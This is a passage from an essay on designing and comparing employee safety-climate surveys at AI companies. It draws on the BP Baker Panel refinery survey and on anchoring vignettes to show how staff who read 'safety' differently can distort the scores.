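It is safest to compare companies using answers from people who share a reading. An analyst can compare Lab A's 2.6 for misalignment with Lab B's 2.8 if both labs asked about readings in the same way, their staff have similar standards, and enough people at each lab have that reading. If 400 people answered at each lab, only 20 at Lab A would have had misalignment in mind. The margin of error for the difference would be about 0.3 points, so the survey couldn't establish that Lab B was ahead.

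If a board wants a single figure, an analyst can weight the readings of "safety" the same way for both companies. If each of the four readings counts for a quarter, Lab A scores 3.55 and Lab B scores 3.75. When one company leads on moderation and the other on misalignment, the ranking depends on the weights, so the board should choose them before it sees the scores, according to which dangers it cares about most.

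Some gaps are too large for the mix of readings to explain. Lab A's scores for the different readings range from 2.6 to 4.2, so two companies with these same scores but different mixes could differ by at most 1.6 points overall. A larger gap must have another source, though it could still come from different standards or a general dislike of management. Without information on readings, an analyst can't calculate this limit and has little basis for ranking two companies that are half a point apart.

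Survey scores are comparable over time only if both the wording and the mix of readings stay stable. A company can ask employees every year what they take "safety" to mean and, if they agree to let researchers link their answers, follow those who had the same reading in both surveys. This also keeps the score from rising because dissatisfied employees resigned. However, people's standards can rise as they learn more about the risks, so a small fall in the score among the same people may mean they have become harder to satisfy.

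Different standards are less likely to distort correlations between answers within a group. Heine and colleagues point out that rating scales remain useful for comparing people who share a standard. Within one team, an analyst could examine whether people who give lower safety marks are also less willing to report problems. The team's members must still mean the same thing by "safety", and both answers must reflect more than their opinion of one manager.

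A company can also test a new practice by introducing it in randomly chosen teams and comparing their scores with the other teams'. With enough teams, the two groups should start with similar mixes of readings, standards and opinions of management. This works for a change such as giving staff more time to review launches, as long as it doesn't alter what they mean by "safety". A training course on catastrophic misalignment probably would alter that. Staff who took it might start judging the company on misalignment and give it lower scores, even if the course had made them better at preventing misalignment.

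## Writing items that staff read in the same way

### A survey about explosions, not injuries

The most direct way to get comparable scores is to define "safety" before anyone answers, and the oil industry has a precedent. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. On the advice of federal accident investigators, BP set up an outside group, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), often called the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker. The panel concluded that BP had improved personal safety, which concerns slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other injuries to individual workers. It also concluded that BP had mistaken its better injury rates for a sign that process safety, the prevention of explosions, fires and dangerous leaks, was acceptable too.

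The panel wanted to survey refinery workers about process safety alone but found no suitable questionnaire, so it wrote one with 65 items. The introduction explained how process safety differs from personal safety and ended, "This survey is about process safety, not personal safety." A separate page defined process safety as "the prevention of unintentional releases of chemicals, energy, or other potentially dangerous materials" that could have a serious effect. It also explained whom workers should think of when they read "refinery management", "supervisor" or "work group".

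In May 2006, 7,451 of the 10,298 employees and contractors at BP's five US refineries (72 percent) took the survey. One item, "Operational pressures do not lead to cutting corners where process safety is concerned," closely resembles the launch-date item. The table shows the percentage who disagreed with it in some groups.

| Group | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
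| Operators | 19 | 11 | 35 | 49 | 28 |
| Engineering professionals | 15 | 5 | 22 | 27 | 17 |
| Operations management | 15 | 5 | 16 | 14 | 7 |
| Contractors | 22 | 30 | 22 | 36 | 25 |

Operators at Toledo were more than four times as likely to disagree as operators at Cherry Point. Both groups had the same type of job and had received the same definition, so different readings of "safety" probably don't explain most of the gap. The panel's interviews also support the result, since hourly workers at Toledo widely believed that production came before process safety, while few people at Cherry Point did. But the ranking depends on who answers, as Cherry Point has the best figures among operators and the second-worst among contractors.

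The definition may not have led everyone to read the items in the same way. When the panel's staff interviewed hourly workers at Texas City a few months before the survey, the workers generally seemed to know little about process safety. In the survey, 35 percent of operators there said their training had not given them a clear understanding of process safety risks. Some of them may have answered with the kind of safety they knew in mind. The panel's account of how it developed the survey doesn't mention checking how workers understood the items.

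Staff could also still read some items as being about personal safety, such as "I can report hazardous conditions without fear of negative consequences." The survey defined a hazard so broadly that a slippery floor would count, so a worker who had once reported one could truthfully agree.

The panel also could not say whether BP was better or worse than other oil companies, because no other company had taken the survey. It decided that managers should pay attention once about 20 percent of a group gave unfavourable answers. This was stricter than the standard companies often apply to staff surveys, because process accidents can be catastrophic. The panel published the questionnaire, but *The impact of the BP baker report*, a survey of 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list, found that few organisations had used it two years later. AI companies would also be unable to compare their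 results if each wrote its own items, even if the items were excellent.

### Four repairs to the launch-date item

"Safety is not compromised to meet launch dates here" leaves open what "safety", "compromised", "launch" and "here" mean. A company could start by adding a definition:

> In this question, "safety" means preventing large-scale harm from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. We do not compromise safety to meet launch dates here.

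This definition fixes the meaning of "safety" for people who read it and keep it in mind, but the other three words are as vague as before. It also lengthens the item from nine words to 28, and someone with forty items to answer may skip the definition because the second sentence looks complete without it. The definition excludes every other danger, so a misuse investigator who knows about a reckless launch can't report it in their answer. A company could instead use a legal definition, such as California's for catastrophic risk, but few employees would remember its thresholds while answering.

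The second repair drops the word "safety" and asks everyone about all four readings:

> The following is not compromised to meet launch dates here:
> a. keeping offensive, illegal or otherwise disallowed material out of our models' outputs
> b. making sure our products work as they should, without false statements, data leaks or breakdowns
> c. stopping people from using our models to do serious harm, such as cyberattacks or weapons work
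> d. preventing large-scale harm from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend

People can't skip the definitions here, because without them there is nothing to rate. But each item now needs four answers, so a forty-item survey would need 160. Respondents may start ticking the same box on every line. Many will know little about some of the four subjects, so the survey needs a "don't know" option. A fifth line for "another kind of safety (please say which)" would catch some concerns the list leaves out, such as the theft of a model.

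A third possibility is to ask about a concrete event:

> This company has launched a model before finishing a planned test for unintended goals. (Yes / No / Don't know)

This removes the ambiguity of both "safety" and "compromised", but most employees wouldn't know whether it had happened. The refinery survey had this problem with an item about whether operators could act, including by shutting equipment down, when devices such as alarms failed. At Whiting, 29 percent of maintenance technicians chose "?", meaning they didn't know or had no opinion.

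The event item also has a less obvious flaw: a company that never plans any tests would get a perfect score. The percentage of staff who say yes also depends on how many of them heard about an event, as well as on what happened. If 60 percent say yes at one lab and 20 percent at another, the first lab may only have been more open with its employees about a single unfinished test.

The last repair names the people and the period:

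> In the past 12 months, the executives who set launch dates have not compromised safety to meet them.

Because the new item names the executives, a content policy specialist and an alignment researcher will both answer about them, and neither can answer about her own team instead. The refinery survey avoided this confusion by asking about supervisors and refinery management in separate items. But the new item still doesn't define "safety" or "compromised". It also covers only the past year, so employees who joined last month can't answer for the whole period, and a reckless launch 13 months ago no longer counts. Naming the executives may also make criticism feel riskier, so more people might soften their answers.

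The repairs work better together:

> In the past 12 months, how often have this company's executives cut short or skipped planned work on the following to meet a launch date? Count both internal and public launches.

The four lines from the second repair would follow, with the options "Never", "Once", "More than once" and "Don't know". Staff have no statement to agree with, so a habit of agreeing can't raise the score. The company would still need another item on whether it plans enough of each kind of work. The combined item is too long to use forty times, but a board could use it for the few decisions that matter most, such as launches, budgets and responses to warnings.

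### Separating meaning from opinion

If two employees answer an item that says only "safety" differently, the analyst can't tell whether they had different dangers in mind or different opinions of the company. The table shows two invented pairs of colleagues. In each pair, an engineer reads "safety" as product reliability and a researcher reads it as preventing misalignment.

| Employee | Original item | Moderation | Reliability | Misuse | Misalignment |
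|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Researcher 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Engineer 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Researcher 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On the original item, the two people in each pair give answers two points apart. The separate items show that the first pair agree about everything and only meant different things by "safety", while the second pair disagree about the company on every danger the items name.

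It matters that everyone rates all four kinds of safety. If people could choose the kind they knew best, engineers would rate reliability and researchers would rate misalignment, so their ratings would again measure different things. When everyone rates all four, a lab's misalignment score no longer depends on how many of its staff happen to think of misalignment. In the example of the two labs, only 20 of Lab A's 400 respondents had misalignment in mind, but all 400 would now rate it.

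But many of those 400 would be guessing. The refinery panel concentrated on groups whose jobs were likely to expose them to process hazards, because it thought they were more likely to know the subject. An AI company could ask respondents how much they know about each of the four areas and report two figures, one for everyone and one for those with first-hand knowledge. The second group will be small for misalignment, and its members may share an outlook, but a large gap between the figures would still be worth a board's attention.

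### Anchoring vignettes

Employees still apply different standards when the items are separate, but political scientists have a method for measuring those differences, called anchoring vignettes. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004), respondents rate their own situation and then rate several fictional people on the same scale. Everyone rates the same fictional people, so a respondent who rates them all lower than someone else does is probably a harsher judge. Researchers can then compare each respondent's rating of her own situation with her ratings of the fictional people.

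A survey of AI companies could use three fictional companies, each of which planned two weeks of tests to find out whether a new model pursued goals its developers had not intended:

- Ash cancelled the tests after three days so that the launch could go ahead on time.
- Birch launched on time with the tests half finished, but gave access to only 100 outside testers until they were complete.
- Cedar postponed the launch until it had finished the tests.

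Employees first rate their own company from 1 to 5, where 5 is best, on whether it compromises on preventing misalignment to meet launch dates. Then they rate Ash, Birch and Cedar in random order. An analyst converts each person's rating of their own company into one of seven positions: 1 is below Ash, 2 is level with Ash, 3 is between Ash and Birch, 4 is level with Birch, 5 is between Birch and Cedar, 6 is level with Cedar and 7 is above Cedar.

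| Employee | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Own company | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former start-up engineer at one lab | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Former nuclear engineer at another lab | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The start-up engineer gives his company a higher mark than the 3 the nuclear engineer gives hers. But he considers his company only as careful as Birch, while she considers hers more careful than Birch. Once the analyst adjusts for their different standards, her company ranks higher.

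King and colleagues tested the method in June 2002 on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones. They asked how much say people had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them. On the ordinary question, the Mexicans reported having less say than the Chinese did, even though Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election that observers widely considered free and fair, and China had had no comparable election.

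Respondents also rated five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. The one with the least say, Moses, can't vote, believes that nobody in government cares and "suffers in silence". Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. Adjusting for how respondents rated the vignettes moved Mexico ahead of China.

The samples were not nationally representative, and there was no direct measure of political influence to check the result against. The result is convincing mainly because it was fairly obvious beforehand which of the two countries should rank higher. Nobody knows how the frontier labs should rank, so a reversal in their order would be much harder to judge.

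One of the method's two assumptions, called response consistency, is that each person uses the scale in the same way for the fictional cases as for their own company. An employee who fears that managers might trace her answers has a reason to flatter her own company but not Ash. Comparing her answers with her vignette ratings would then make her company look better than she believes it is.

The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands each case the same way, apart from random error. King and colleagues point out that their vignettes would fail if some respondents thought of influence through elections and others of influence through personal connections. The method corrects for differences in how people use the answer options, but not for differences in how they understand the question.

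This is a serious weakness for a survey item that says only "safety". Suppose a product engineer takes the word to mean reliability. None of the three cases mentions a bug, so he gives each company a 4. He then remembers an outage at his own company and gives it a 3, which puts it in position 1, below Ash. The result suggests that his company is more careless about misalignment than one that cancels its tests, although he never considered misalignment.

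His three identical ratings would at least look suspicious, and if many people on one team gave identical ratings, an analyst should suspect that the team read the item differently. But some misreadings don't show up in the ratings of the cases. An employee might rate her own company with content filters in mind, then read three cases that are plainly about misalignment and put them in the right order. Placing her company's rating among the other three would then compare filters at her company with tests at Ash, Birch and Cedar. Vignettes therefore can't replace a clear item, and a company should add them only after interviews or probes have shown that staff read the item as intended.

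Vignettes also take time, since three for each of forty items would mean 120 extra ratings. A statistical version of the method needs vignette ratings from only a random sample of respondents. It uses those ratings to estimate how standards vary with characteristics such as country or age, then applies the estimates to everyone. At an AI company, the characteristics could be job role and previous industry. The more standards depend on things the survey didn't ask about, the worse the method works for individuals.

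### The case for a broad item

Some researchers might prefer to leave "safety" undefined on purpose, so that each employee can judge the company on the kind of safety she knows best. Safety climate is about whether caution or speed takes priority when the two conflict. A content policy specialist and an alignment researcher both face that conflict. If both report that speed usually takes priority, they have told the board something important about the company, even though one was thinking of filters and the other of deceptive models.

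Broad items also let staff report dangers that nobody thought to list. A 2022 survey with four defined risks might have given staff no way to report an agent that breaks out of its test environment. King and colleagues note that very concrete questions about big concepts often give more reliable measurements but not more valid ones. Staff might answer the item about unfinished tests very consistently, but it would still cover only a small part of what a board means by putting safety first.

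The argument for a broad item depends on a company having one general attitude to safety that shows up in every kind of safety work. BP's experience is the best reason to doubt this. The company made real progress on personal safety while process safety lagged. If the panel had asked whether management gave "safety" a high priority, many workers could have thought of hard hats and injury statistics and honestly said yes.

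A company can test whether staff read a broad safety item in the same way by asking it before the four specific items, so that those can't influence the answers. If answers to the broad item correlate about equally with all four specific ratings in every team, the item probably measures something general, although that could be staff's opinion of management. If the content team's answers correlate only with its ratings of moderation, and the alignment team's only with its ratings of misalignment, the broad score averages ratings of different things.

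A broad item about safety is still useful within a team whose members read it in the same way, because a sudden fall in the score is a reason to ask what happened. But a board can't tell from the score how staff rate the company on misalignment, and the score is a poor basis for ranking companies whose staff do different jobs. For those purposes, it is more important that staff read an item in the same way than that it covers many kinds of safety.

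### What a published survey should include

A reader who sees only that "82 percent of staff are positive about safety" can't check any of this. A company that publishes results should print every item exactly as staff saw it, with its introduction, definitions and answer options, and state the intended reading. The table shows an example entry for one item, with invented figures.

| Part of the entry | Example |
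|---|---|
| Exact item | "In the past 12 months, how often have this company's executives cut short or skipped planned work on preventing large-scale harm from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, to meet a launch date?" |
| Intended reading | Tests and safeguards against misalignment that the company had planned in writing, for internal and public launches |
| Answers | Never 38%, once 14%, more than once 9%, don't know 39% |
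| Probe results by team | Share who read the item as intended: research 88%, product 64%, policy 71%, sales and finance 52% |
| Common misreading | Work on preventing misuse by criminals, mostly in product and sales |
| Revisions | Last year's item said "safety". A random half of staff answered the old version again this year. |

The "don't know" answers belong in the entry because they can change what the other answers mean. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel gave the example of two items that each get 75 percent favourable answers. If the other 25 percent chose "?", there may be little to worry about, but unfavourable answers would be a cause for concern. Yet many of the panel's own tables show only the unfavourable answers, so readers can't work out how many people chose "?".

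Probe results by team are the hardest to publish. The panel promised workers that it would report no results for groups of fewer than 15, and combined smaller groups with larger ones. Under that rule, a five-person alignment team would never appear separately. It would be better to merge it with teams that read the item similarly than with sixty product engineers. If several labs used the same items, an outside body could pool the results and publish them by job instead of by company, which would protect small teams and show whether alignment researchers at different labs read an item the same way.

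The entry should also give the old wording of any item that has changed. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong warn that a revision that solves a problem in one setting can make answers harder to compare with those from other settings. In the example, a random half of staff answered the old version so that readers can allow for the effect of the new wording.

The item reports in *The Response-Process-Evaluation Method* include common misreadings. Many companies would be tempted to leave these out because they make a survey look flawed, but another lab writing its own survey could learn a lot from a list of failed wordings, and might otherwise adopt one.
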